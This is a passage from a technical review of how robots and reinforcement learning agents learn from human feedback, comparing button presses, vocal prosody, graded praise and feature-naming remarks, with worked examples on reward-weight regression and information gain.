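Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, used spoken feedback to teach a humanoid robot called Nico to wave. Nico could choose from nine waves, which differed in the width and speed of the elbow's swing. After each wave, the tutor commented on it aloud. A detector separated the speech from background noise, and a second program measured 15 properties of its prosody. That program then found the three most similar utterances in a set of examples from the same tutor, each labelled as approval or disapproval, and classified the new comment by majority vote.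 A standard reinforcement learning algorithm used these labels to choose the next wave, and over repeated rounds Nico arrived at the wave the tutor wanted.

The program did not use the tutor's words, so a tutor could in principle have praised the robot in any language, or in nonsense syllables. However, both the speech detector and the classifier learned from the tutor's own voice, and the published result covers a single speaker. Another tutor would have had to record and label examples first. The system measured 15 properties of the voice but reduced them to approval or disapproval, so Nico's tutor could have given the learning algorithm the same information with two buttons. Nothing in this experiment indicates that a warmer "good" would have counted for more than a cool one.

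Prosody can also show which word the speaker thinks is important. *Toward Real Time Word Based Prosody Recognition* describes a measure that Saunders, Lehmann and colleagues devised in 2011 for people talking to a childlike humanoid robot:

salience of a word = pitch × energy × duration

Each quantity is normalised so that a naturally loud speaker doesn't appear to stress everything. An ordinary word with a value of 1 on all three has a salience of 1, while a word with 1.2 for pitch, 1.5 for energy and 1.4 for duration has a salience of about 2.5. Stressing "very" this much in "that was *very* good" could justify a higher score than speaking the sentence evenly. But a stressed "good" and a stressed "bad" can both have a salience of 2.5, so a program still needs the words, or some other property of the voice, to tell praise from criticism. Loudness is also ambiguous, since people raise their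 voices in delight, in anger, or because the robot isn't responding.

For these reasons, prosody seems best suited to supplementing another signal. Knierim and colleagues (2024) argue for this use from two exploratory studies. In one, people gave voice feedback to an agent that was learning by reinforcement. In the other, the researchers analysed restricted audio from people demonstrating how to play three Atari games. They found that prosody carried a significant amount of information about events in the task, and they suggest that it can improve learning when an agent also gets explicit feedback. The Atari players were demonstrating, not judging. If their voices still reflected what was happening in the game, a microphone could pick up something useful even when the trainer doesn't mean to give feedback. It could also pick up much that is unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a player's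 surprise at the game.

*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of tone deciding the meaning of a remark. The paper presents HEAR, a robot control system that receives continuous sound along with camera images and a written instruction, and tests it on tasks that a robot can't do properly without sound. In one simulated task, a robot lifts one of two identical bottles, and a voice answers "Yes!" or "Yes?". "Yes!" means that the robot has the right bottle and should keep hold of it, while "Yes?" expresses doubt and means that it should switch to the other.

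Nie and colleagues compared HEAR with several other systems, each over 100 trials. Two of these, OpenVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and an instruction into movements. Neither normally takes in sound, so the researchers made one version that received a transcript and another that received a picture of the sound wave as an extra camera view. The other two, Play it by Ear and ManiWAV, are smaller networks that take in audio directly.

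| System | What it receives from the microphone | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HEAR | audio | 89% |
| π0.5 | picture of the sound wave | 73% |
| π0.5 | transcript | 70% |
| π0.5 | nothing | 48% |
| OpenVLA | picture of the sound wave | 60% |
| OpenVLA | transcript | 59% |
| OpenVLA | nothing | 33% |
| Play it by Ear | audio | 38% |
| ManiWAV | audio | 31% |

If both answers are equally common, a robot that handles the bottles perfectly but guesses the answer will succeed half the time. Without sound, π0.5 did about that well. With a transcript it reached 70 per cent, which is odd because the word is "yes" in both cases and Nie and colleagues describe the two transcripts as nearly identical. Perhaps the recogniser sometimes wrote a question mark, but they do not explain the result. The picture of the sound wave was not meaningfully better than the transcript, as the results differed by only three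 trials in a hundred. The picture shows how loud the sound is from moment to moment, but not most of the changes in pitch.

HEAR's lead of 16 points over the next best system is too large to be due to chance. It does not establish that a robot needs the audio itself rather than a transcript, because the two smallest networks received the audio and did worse than π0.5, which received no sound. Nie and colleagues attribute the general weakness of these networks to their limited capacity. HEAR also has a more elaborate design than π0.5, including a memory for recent sounds and a core model that already had broad training on speech and other audio. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough system can use intonation, but not how much of HEAR's advantage comes from receiving it. The scores also include failures to handle the bottles, so HEAR may have understood the tone in more than 89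 per cent of the trials.

HEAR used the tone of the "Yes!" to choose its next action, but did not learn from it for later occasions, as TAMER does from a button press. It had been trained on demonstrations in which a scripted controller, with access to the correct choice of bottle, reacted correctly to each answer. The researchers did not include this task in their tests on a physical robot, where motor noise and echoes would make intonation harder to pick out. Still, a program that can tell the two answers apart could easily turn "keep or switch" into the "+1 or −1" that a learning algorithm needs. A word table or a sentiment analyser could not do this from the word "yes" alone.

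### What "excellent" is worth

Nico's tutor and the voice in the bottle task could each convey only two verdicts, while the word table and the sentiment analyser gave degrees of approval. The gaps between those degrees differ widely. In the table, "excellent" is worth five times as much as "good", while the sentiment analyser scores "well done" a third higher than "fine". The words are different, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to believe that the gap between good and very good is 400 per cent for one trainer and 33 per cent for another. The table's numbers come from the researchers and the analyser's from a general-purpose language service, not from the trainers themselves.

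For many purposes this doesn't matter. An agent that has to choose between two trips, one of which always gets "excellent" and the other always "good", only needs to know which word is better. The exact numbers begin to matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the arm can carry the mug slowly, which always gets a "good", or try a quicker movement that sometimes gets an "excellent" and otherwise a "bad". With the values in the table, and with p as the chance of an "excellent", the quick movement is the better choice if

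50p − 10(1 − p) > 10

This is true whenever p is above one third. Now suppose that this trainer considers an excellent trip only twice as good as a good one, so that 20 would have been the right number. The quick movement is then worthwhile only if p is above two thirds. An arm that succeeds half the time would take the risk under the table's values, although the trainer would prefer that it didn't. She used the words correctly and the table ranks them correctly. The only error is the table's number for "excellent", which she never saw.

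The values also affect how fast an agent learns and how it responds to later praise. In COACH, one "excellent" changes the policy five times as much as one "good". In TAMER, praise can lower the agent's prediction for an action. Suppose the prediction has settled at 10 after the trainer has said "good" many times. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single "excellent" raises it to 10 + 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 18, and the next "good" lowers it to 18 + 0.2 × (10 − 18) = 16.4. If the trainer meant "not quite as good as last time", the drop is what she wanted. But many people vary their words to avoid repeating themselves, and if she uses "excellent" and "good" interchangeably, the prediction changes with her wording even though her opinion hasn't changed.

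People differ in how freely they hand out their strongest praise. A simple statistical model, known as the ordered probit, makes the consequences clear. Let v be what a piece of behaviour is worth to the trainer. Her impression on any occasion is v plus some random variation, and she says "excellent" if the impression exceeds a personal threshold t. If the variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then

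P("excellent") = 1 − Φ(t − v)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take an ordinary trip with v = 0.5 and an outstanding one with v = 2, and compare a generous trainer, whose threshold is 1, with a sparing one, whose threshold is 2. (All these figures are invented.)

| Trainer | Says "excellent" after an ordinary trip | Says "excellent" after an outstanding trip |
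|---|---|---|
| Generous (t = 1) | 31% | 84% |
| Sparing (t = 2) | 7% | 50% |

The generous trainer is 2.7 times as likely to say "excellent" after an outstanding trip as after an ordinary one, and the sparing trainer is about 7.5 times as likely. The word is therefore much stronger evidence of an outstanding trip when the sparing trainer says it, but a fixed table scores it as +50 for both.

The thresholds may also change. Kim and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume a fixed standard of reward, but the people they recorded did not apply one. Slider ratings also shifted in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog-training study, and there is no reason to expect adjectives to be more stable.

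A designer can calibrate a trainer's words in several ways, each with a drawback. The trainer can assign numbers to the words herself, which takes a minute but relies on her knowing which numbers fit. In a longer session, she can comment on recorded trips that she has already ranked, so that a program can estimate her thresholds. The designer can also use her ordinary remarks and rescale the scores so that every trainer has the same average and spread. However, a high average may mean that the trainer is generous or that the agent has become good at the task, and rescaling removes both effects.

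A more cautious designer can use only the order of the words, so that "excellent" means better than "good" but not by any set amount. The agent then learns from comparisons between trips that the same person judged within a short time, much as *Pref-GUIDE* does with numerical scores. This loses part of what graded feedback was supposed to add, because the comparisons don't record how much better one trip was than another, and it would not settle the choice between the slow movement and the risky one.

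Neither the navigation study nor the table-balancing study tested whether scoring remarks by strength helped the agents learn. This would be easy to test. A researcher could record the remarks once, then train one group of agents on the full scores and another on only their signs, with every positive score replaced by the same positive number and every negative score by the same negative one. If the second group learned just as well, scoring "excellent" above "good" would have added nothing, at least for that algorithm on that task. Until someone runs this comparison, there is good evidence that a program can tell spoken praise from spoken criticism most of the time, but very little evidence that it can tell how much praise the trainer meant.

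## Remarks that name what was good or bad

A sentiment score for "passing over the laptop is bad" records that the trainer is unhappy, but not that the remark is about the laptop. Sumers and colleagues designed a method that records both. It finds the features that a remark concerns, scores how positive the remark is, and combines the two to estimate the trainer's reward weights. The technique comes from the analysis of customer reviews, where a reviewer may praise a camera's lens and complain about its battery in the same sentence.

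### Finding what a remark is about

The method sorts remarks into three forms. An evaluative remark, such as "Good job", judges what the agent has just done. An imperative remark says what the agent should have done instead, as in "You should have gone to the living room". A descriptive, or feature-naming, remark names a property of the behaviour that the trainer likes or dislikes, as in "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen".

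The form determines where the program looks for features. It fills in a list, f, with one number for each feature:

- evaluative: how often the feature occurred in the behaviour the trainer just watched;
- imperative: how often the feature occurs in the behaviour the remark recommends;
- descriptive: 1 if the remark names the feature, 0 if it doesn't.

The program then scales the list so that its entries add up to 1, which gives the three forms equal weight.

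The software split each message into separate remarks at punctuation marks, so "nice route, too fast" would count as two. A classifier trained on 685 labelled remarks from pilot experiments determined each remark's form. The software identified features using lists of synonyms, such as "pink", "magenta" and "purple". A sentiment analyser built for social media gave each remark a score from −1 to 1, which the researchers multiplied by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17 and "Not a good move" scored −10.

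### From a remark to reward weights

The method assumes that a remark's sentiment, ζ, reflects the weights of the features it concerns, plus some random variation:

ζ = f·w + noise

Here w is the hidden list of reward weights, and the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ². The learner's belief about the weights is also a normal distribution. It has a mean for each weight, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the weights depend on each other. After each remark, Bayesian linear regression updates the belief. The standard formulas are:

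k = Σf / (f·Σf + σ²)

new μ = μ + k × (ζ − f·μ)

new Σ = Σ − k(Σf)ᵀ

The second line has the same form as TAMER's update, with k in place of the fixed learning rate. Because k shrinks as the learner's uncertainty falls, the first remark about a feature changes its weight a lot and the tenth changes it very little.

Sumers and colleagues started every weight at 0 with a variance of 25, so each weight has about a 95 per cent probability of being between −10 and 10. They set the noise variance to 0.5. Suppose the robot with the mug uses the same settings. It has just carried the mug quickly over the laptop, without tilting it or brushing past anyone, and the trainer's remark has a sentiment of −10.

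If she says "Not good", the remark concerns the whole trip, so f is ½ for both the laptop and speed, and 0 for the rest. Then f·Σf = 25 × (¼ + ¼) = 12.5, and k is 12.5 / 13, or about 0.96, for both features. If she says "Passing over the laptop is bad", f is 1 for the laptop and 0 for the rest, and k for the laptop is 25 / 25.5, or about 0.98.

| Remark | Laptop weight | Speed weight | Laptop variance | Speed variance |
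|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any remark) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| "Not good" | −9.6 | −9.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| "Passing over the laptop is bad" | −9.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |

After the second remark, the learner's estimate of the laptop weight is nearly certain and its estimate of the speed weight is unchanged, which is correct. After "Not good", the learner attributes the criticism equally to both. It estimates the average of the two weights well, but the difference between them still has a variance of 50.

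The learner makes some use of that remaining uncertainty when it chooses its next behaviour. It draws one set of weights at random from its belief and does whatever is best for those weights. One draw may put the laptop at −13 and speed at −6, and the next may reverse them. If the arm has to choose between a fast trip clear of the laptop and a slow trip over it, it will sometimes try one and sometimes the other, and the trainer's next verdict will help to show which weights are right. A TAMER agent always takes the option that looks best and has no such mechanism.

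Scaling f so that its entries add up to 1 also has a drawback when the trainer explains her evaluation. Suppose she says "Not good" and then adds "Passing over the laptop is bad". A person would conclude that speed was probably fine, but the regression leaves the weight for speed at −9.3. With the scaling, "Not good" means that the *average* weight of the two features is about −10, so if the laptop's weight is −10, the weight for speed must be about −10 too. Without the scaling, "Not good" would mean that the two weights *add up* to −10. The laptop would then account for the whole sum, and the weight for speed would return to −0.2. However, the scaling also prevents an evaluation of a long trip with many features from counting for much more than a description.

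Imperative remarks cause a different problem in this example. Suppose the trainer says "Going round the laptop would have been better", and the learner assumes that the recommended trip would still have been fast. Speed is then that trip's only feature, so the learner assigns the positive sentiment to speed and leaves the laptop's weight unchanged. This happens because every feature on the robot's list is a fault, and the trainer is recommending the absence of one. A learner could avoid this by subtracting the actual trip's features from the recommended trip's features, which would leave −1 for the laptop and 0 for speed.

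This regression gives the same result whatever the order of the remarks, so its estimates adjust slowly when a trainer changes her mind. The formula for the new Σ doesn't contain ζ, so each remark reduces the learner's uncertainty even if it contradicts the last one. If the trainer gives the laptop a −10 and then a +10, the learner's estimate of how much she values laptops ends up near zero, with high confidence.

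### What people typed

Sumers and colleagues studied how people teach when nobody tells them how. They recruited 208 people online and put them in pairs. In each of ten rounds, one person steered a robot among 20 coloured shapes and had time to visit only one of four corners. Collecting a shape earned between −10 and 10 points. Its colour determined whether the points were positive or negative, and its form determined how many. Only the other person, the teacher, could see these values, which differed between pairs. After each round, the teacher typed whatever she liked into the chat.

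Evaluative feedback appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34 per cent and imperative feedback in 6 per cent, with some rounds containing more than one form. An automatic classifier that makes some mistakes produced these figures. Teachers tended to describe features in the early rounds and switch to praise and criticism as the learners improved. This trend reversed when learners scored poorly in the sixth round.

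This pattern makes sense if teachers have an idea of what the learner is missing. A learner who knows nothing can use "pink squares are good" immediately. Once he is collecting pink squares, "great job" is enough, because his own behaviour shows what the praise is for. Sumers and colleagues think instructions were rare because describing the best route is harder than saying which objects are worth having. Instructions might be more common on a task with fewer possible actions.

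### Three learners

The researchers built three artificial learners. The first, which they call "literal", is the regression described above.

The second learner, "pragmatic", adds two assumptions about what people leave unsaid, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. One is that speakers are brief. Teachers often typed just "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good, so the pragmatic learner gives a remark with neutral sentiment a score of +15. The other is that speakers mention what is relevant. If a teacher praises pink circles, the other objects are probably not worth collecting, so after each update the learner makes another, applying a score of −30 to all the features the first update did not concern.

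The third learner is a small neural network that takes the words of a remark and the features of the behaviour and predicts the reward weights directly, without being given rules about forms or sentiment. It learned from 388 rounds of the human games. The researchers made additional training examples from these rounds by swapping colours and shapes in the messages and making the same swaps in the rewards.

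Another 148 people then each taught one of the three learners live, again by typing. The researchers also tested the learners on recorded remarks. Sumers and colleagues report the results as a percentage of the best possible score, averaged over ten rounds of learning:

| Learner | Live teacher | Recorded, one teacher | Recorded, all teachers mixed | Evaluative remarks only | Descriptive remarks only |
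|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – | – | – |

With live teachers, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The network and the literal learner were too close to tell apart. The pragmatic learner also came within two points of the human learners, though that comparison is rough. The human learners saw their scores after each round, which gave them extra information about what the shapes were worth, but some ignored their teachers, and the researchers kept those pairs in the data.

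Live teaching was not significantly better than replayed remarks overall, but its advantage grew from round to round. Unlike a recording, a live teacher can respond to the particular learner's mistakes.

The last two columns are the most direct evidence on whether naming a feature helps. In the mug example, naming the laptop was decisive. Here, naming a feature gained the pragmatic learner about eight points, the literal learner two and the network none. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that teachers gave most of their verdicts after the learners had improved. Praise for a round in which someone collected only pink squares already points to pink squares, just as "not good" after a slow trip over the laptop would point to the laptop. Ten verdicts on different rounds also rule out many explanations that one verdict leaves open. Naming a feature should therefore help most early on,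 or when the agent's behaviour always combines the same features.

These columns are the study's closest comparison with buttons, since an evaluative remark conveys little more than a press would. The comparison is still rough, because the sentiment scores distinguished strong praise from weak. The researchers also did not assign teachers to one style or the other, so the two columns draw on different remarks from different stages of the game. Imperative remarks alone gave 16.7 for the literal learner and 31.7 for the pragmatic one.

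### Complaints about a named feature

The network mishandled one kind of remark, descriptions with negative sentiment. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to how few teachers wrote them, and expect more data to help. The gap is awkward because people who supervise a household robot may mostly make remarks of this kind. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", from the start of the paper, is a negative description, and so are all of the mug trainer's remarks about the laptop.

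The pragmatic rules also look unsafe for complaints. When the trainer says "Passing over the laptop is bad", the laptop's weight falls to −9.8 as before. The second update then applies a score of −30 to the three features she didn't mention. If they share it equally, each falls to about −28. The laptop now has the best weight of the four, so the arm would pass over it rather than move fast. The rule suits a game in which teachers mostly name things worth collecting. For a list of possible faults, a second update with a score of 0 would still assume that the trainer would have mentioned anything else that mattered, but it wouldn't treat the features she left out as bad.

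The other rule gives the wrong result for "The mug's over the laptop again". None of the words is positive or negative, so the remark would count as praise with a score of +15, and the laptop's weight would rise to +14.7. "Too fast" would likewise raise the weight for speed if the sentiment analyser treated both words as neutral.

Sumers and colleagues chose the −30 by trying different values. They call their approach a heuristic and suggest that a model of how teachers reason could improve on it. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues considered computational models of how people talk about their preferences to be still missing, and set out to provide one.

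### Language models in place of word lists

Lists of synonyms worked in the game because the researchers had picked colours and shapes that are easy to name. On a real desk, a trainer might call the laptop "my computer", "the MacBook" or "my whole thesis". A large language model can link all of these to the same object without a list, and will probably recognise "The mug's over the laptop again" as a complaint. Designers still have to decide what the model should produce, and recent systems differ in this.

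*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) presents ECLAIR, a system that takes spoken remarks. Its code repository describes two phases. A language model first translates the trainer's words into up to three kinds of value: an evaluation of the last action, a correction of it, and guidance for the next one. The invented remark "No, too fast, go round the laptop next" would supply all three. The system then combines these values to shape the robot's behaviour. Tarakli and colleagues tested the system with real participants.

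ECLAIR covers more of what people say than a sentiment analyser does, and it addresses a problem seen in Kim and colleagues' recordings, where people mixed judgements with directions. However, all three of its values concern actions. A complaint about the laptop can change what the robot does on this trip, but whether the lesson carries over to a different desk depends on how the learning algorithm generalises. In Sumers and colleagues' method, the lesson carries over automatically because the complaint changes the weight of a feature that any desk may have.

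Designers also choose how much of the agent should handle language directly. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) groups ECLAIR with systems that make language feedback part of the training signal or the robot's controls. Its own design first translates reports into numbers, so the decision-making program doesn't need to understand language. The regression on reward weights follows this second pattern. A designer can inspect the features and sentiment that the program extracted from a remark to see where it went wrong.

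#### Labels for each moment

*From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn written feedback into labels for individual states, then trains a reward model on those labels. Suppose the trainer watches a whole trip and writes "fine until it went over the laptop". A single score would have to average the good and bad parts. State-level labels can mark the moments before the laptop as good and those above it as bad, so the remark also solves much of the credit assignment problem. The reward model can then generalize to states that nobody has commented on.

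In studies with human participants, Urcelay et al. found that their method, which learns from written comments, approximated the reward function accurately and performed significantly better than baseline methods with fewer interactions. They contrast it with preference feedback, in which a person watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of such comparisons to their simplicity and ease of use. They are a natural alternative to written comments, but they aren't live button presses. Fewer interactions also may not mean less work, since writing a sentence takes longer than choosing between two clips.

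#### Ratings with comments

In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 write the code for the gestures that the humanoid robot Pepper makes while talking. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants watched videos of the robot and rated its gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. They could also type a comment, such as "arms barely moved". The study used 50 phrases, and each gesture received 20 evaluations per round.

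The researchers used the feedback in two ways. They used the average ratings to pair higher-rated gestures with lower-rated ones, and fine-tuned the model to prefer the higher-rated gesture in each pair. They also had a language model summarise the comments on each gesture, and added the summary to the prompt for the next round, together with the average ratings, the phrase and the old code. This second method doesn't change the model's weights.

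Ratings were significantly higher in the fifth round than in the first on all three scales and for all five types of phrase, but the gains were moderate. Relevance rose from 2.00 to 2.78 for phrases of encouragement, while expressiveness rose by at most 0.32 for any type of phrase. Only about half of the final evaluations were above 3.

Lee and colleagues then tested the notes in the prompt and the fine-tuning separately. The notes produced the largest gains overall, and fine-tuning helped mainly with relevance and fluidity. Without the notes, the fine-tuned model used the same four or five gestures for everything. Fine-tuning used only the ratings, but the notes contained both the comments and the average ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the comments account for the larger gains. Running the same prompts once with the comments and once with only the ratings would have been an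 easy way to find out.

Some comments after the first round discouraged the use of the arms, and in the second round the model largely stopped moving them. In the third, it favoured head nods for many phrases. The model had learned which feature the participants criticised, but not the limits of their complaint. A trainer who says "too fast" to the robot with the mug could end up with an arm that hardly moves. Reward weights have a similar weakness, because a negative weight on speed lowers the reward for every increase in speed, even though the trainer may only have wanted a moderate pace.

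The participants rated videos and typed comments instead of training the robot live, and they never saw how their comments were used. Each note combined the views of many people, so someone whose taste differed from the average had little influence on the robot.

#### How much to reduce a remark

A project page on *Vision-Language Models for Dense Feedback Reward* describes a setup closer to TAMER, in which an observer gives feedback in natural language. The project aims to make better use of the full range between the worst and best scores. The researchers conclude that language made the interaction richer but needs careful handling to limit variability. Generous and sparing trainers pose the same problem, and a language model doesn't solve it just by understanding the words.

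*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) objects to reducing remarks to single numbers. People's feedback is often mixed, emotional or uncertain, as in "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", and one number cannot represent that. The paper proposes training language models on the feedback itself.

The objection is strong against a single sentiment score for a whole remark but weaker against reward weights. "Nice route, too fast" can raise one weight and lower another, so mixed feedback isn't lost if the program splits the remark correctly. The published method does lose uncertainty, because it uses a noise variance of 0.5 for every remark, but this is easy to change. If a language model classified "maybe the laptop's a bit of a problem" as hesitant and the regression used a noise variance of 25 for it, a sentiment of −10 would move the laptop's weight to −5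 instead of −9.8, and the weight's variance would fall only to 12.5. The learner would tend to avoid the laptop, but later feedback could change the weight more easily.

A robot that carries mugs could combine the two approaches by using a language model to fill in f, ζ and the noise variance, and a regression to estimate the weights. The language model could also flag remarks that fit none of the features. With Sumers and colleagues' word lists, a remark such as "that whine is horrible" matches no feature. If the classifier labels it evaluative, the regression attributes the complaint about the noisy motors to whatever else the arm was doing, which on this trip means the laptop and the speed. If a language model outputs "none of these" instead, the weights stay the same and the designer can see which feature is missing from the list.

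## How much a press and a remark tell the agent

How much a named feature helped in the coloured-shapes game of Sumers and colleagues depended partly on the learner. Information theory measures the signal separately. The agent's uncertainty about what the trainer wants is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible answers. Information gain is the amount by which a signal lowers H. Its unit is the bit, and one bit reduces two equally likely possibilities to one. Assume for now that the trainer never presses the wrong button and that every word arrives as she said it.

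### The mug example in bits

One of four things might bother the trainer of the mug-carrying arm: passing over the laptop, speed, tilt, or brushing past a person. If all four are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When the arm carries the mug quickly over the laptop, a negative press leaves the laptop and speed as possibilities, and a positive press leaves tilt and the person. Either way two of the four remain, so the press yields 1 bit. If the trainer instead says "passing over the laptop is bad", only one possibility remains, so the remark yields 2 bits.

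That comparison slightly favours the remark. A trainer who comments only on what she has just seen can't complain about tilt after a trip without any. On half of such trips nothing will have bothered her, and "that was fine" yields 1 bit, like a press. Her remarks therefore average 1.5 bits. The average depends on how many of the four faults the trip contained:

| Faults on the trip | Press | Remark that names the culprit if it occurred |
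|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

A negative press identifies the fault when a trip has only one, so a spoken remark adds nothing. If the trip has all four faults, the agent could have predicted the press and learns nothing from it.

Presses can give the agent as much information as a remark if it chooses its next trip well. Suppose the arm first goes fast over the laptop, then slowly over the laptop with the mug tilted. Two negative presses mean the fault is the laptop, negative then positive means speed, positive then negative means tilt, and two positives mean the person. Together, the two presses give the full 2 bits. With 16 possible faults, four well-chosen trips are enough, since each can halve the list. But if the arm can show only one of the 16 faults at a time, a press gives 0.34 bits on average, and the agent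 may have to test nearly all of them.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) has a proof on a related problem. It compares asking people which of two clips they prefer with asking them to label a clip by category. The chance that a preference is informative about one particular category shrinks roughly as 1 divided by the number of categories, while a label is informative whenever the clip belongs to any relevant category. The proof slightly favors labels, since it counts a label about any relevant category but counts a preference only if it concerns that particular category.

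In principle, the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) solves the problem of choosing the trips. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the reward weights. In practice, the agent has to make trips that it thinks have an even chance of annoying the trainer, which a TAMER agent won't do on purpose.

### What grades add

A trainer who chooses among k grades sends at most log₂ k bits per verdict. That is 1 bit for two buttons, 2.32 for a five-point scale and 3.32 for a rating from 1 to 10. She reaches the maximum only if she uses every grade equally often. Suppose she has a five-word scale but says "good" 45 per cent of the time, "fine" 45 per cent and "bad" 10 per cent, and never says "excellent" or "terrible". Each verdict then carries at most 1.37 bits.

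Grades add nothing in the mug example as it stands, because the culprit is either present or absent, but they help when faults come in degrees. Suppose the arm makes a trip that stays clear of the laptop (0), goes a little too fast (⅓), tilts the mug a good deal (⅔) and runs straight into someone (1). The reward is then 0, −⅓, −⅔ or −1, depending on the culprit, so a verdict on a four-grade scale identifies the culprit without the trainer having to name it. This only works if the trainer grades on the scale that the program assumes.

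Some evidence suggests that grades help with real people. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users moved a slider to show how much they preferred one trajectory to another. The robot learned significantly better than from plain choices, although the users did not find the slider more expressive. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes ordered labels from "poor" to "excellent" as richer than comparisons, but more demanding for the person giving them.

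### When words add nothing

"Good job" carries no more information than a positive press. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) illustrates this with guesses about a coin, where the reply "match" or "miss" carries 1 bit, the same as a binary reward. The reply can carry more only if it adds something, such as that the coin seems to favour tails. Errors can make a verbal evaluation less informative than a button press. In a worked example in *DIANOIA* (2026), with assumed error rates, a reliable pass-or-fail test conveys 0.971 bits and a language model's written assessment conveys 0.446.

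Even a remark that names a feature doesn't always carry more information in total than a verdict on the whole trip. In the regression that Sumers and colleagues use, the information from one numerical score is

½ log₂(1 + f·Σf / σ²)

where f is again the list of features, Σ the learner's uncertainty and σ² the noise variance. Keep the earlier settings (prior variance 25, noise variance 0.5) and the fast trip over the laptop.

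| What the score concerns | Total information | About the laptop weight alone | About the difference between the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the laptop and speed weights | 3.33 bits | 0.49 | 0 |
| Average of the two weights | 2.35 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Laptop weight only | 2.84 | 2.84 | 0.49 |

A score for the sum carries half a bit more information than a score for the laptop alone, because the sum was more uncertain beforehand. The published method scales the sum into an average, which reverses the order. The ranking by total therefore depends on how the sum is scaled and is little help in judging the value of naming a feature.

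The last column is more useful, because only the difference matters when the arm must choose between a fast trip that avoids the laptop and a slow trip over it. Even a precise score for the whole trip gives the learner no information about that difference. A score of −10 for the laptop alone makes the learner about 97 per cent sure that the fast trip is better, because naming the feature shows the learner what the low score is for.

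All these totals exceed the 1 bit that a press carries because the model treats a remark as a very precise measurement. A noise variance of 0.5 means a typical error of about 0.7 on a scale from −30 to 30, and people's adjectives are unlikely to be that precise. With a noise variance of 25, the score for the laptop alone would carry half a bit.

### Bits per minute

Suppose a press takes one second and a remark takes four. If the trainer never had to wait for new behaviour to judge, a minute of presses at 1 bit each would yield 60 bits, and a minute of remarks at 2 bits each would yield 30. But if the trainer must first watch a ten-second trip, presses yield about 5.5 bits a minute and remarks about 8.6. The two rates are equal when a trip takes two seconds, or five seconds if remarks average 1.5 bits, as they did for trips with two faults. Buttons therefore suit agents that act quickly,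 such as Knox and Stone's Tetris player, while remarks suit slower ones, such as a robot that takes ten seconds to cross a desk.

The timings are invented, but *ProCompNav* (2026) allows a rough check. In that study, a robot asked its user questions to work out which object to go to. Twenty participants took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer a binary question and 9.25 seconds to answer an open-ended one. Of the open-ended answers in Korean, 89 per cent had three words or fewer, so most of the extra time presumably went on thinking of an answer. With these times and 2 bits per remark, a press and a remark tie when a trip takes about four seconds. People may be faster or slower when judging behaviour they have just watched than when answering a robot's questions.

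Frequent presses also help only while the agent is doing something new. Sixty presses after sixty identical trips give 1 bit in total, and in the mug example the agent has nothing left to learn after 2 bits. A trainer can save time by speaking during the next trip, but then the program has to work out which trip she means.

Researchers have studied the benefits of feedback more than the costs of collecting it. *FOSSIL* (2025), which trains agents with language feedback on flawed attempts, notes that such feedback may cost more to collect than numerical rewards but leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

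### Feedback as a choice among options

So far the agent has interpreted presses by ruling out suspects and remarks by reading off a name. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one model for both. (This is not the Jeon of the table-balancing robot.) They treat any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, and the person is more likely to choose options that translate into behaviour she values:

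P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option she chose, r is the reward of the behaviour it stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how consistently she picks the best option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses the best. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from her choice, giving more weight to reward functions that would have made that choice likely. When several pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the agent multiplies their probabilities, so it can use both presses and remarks to update the same belief about the reward.

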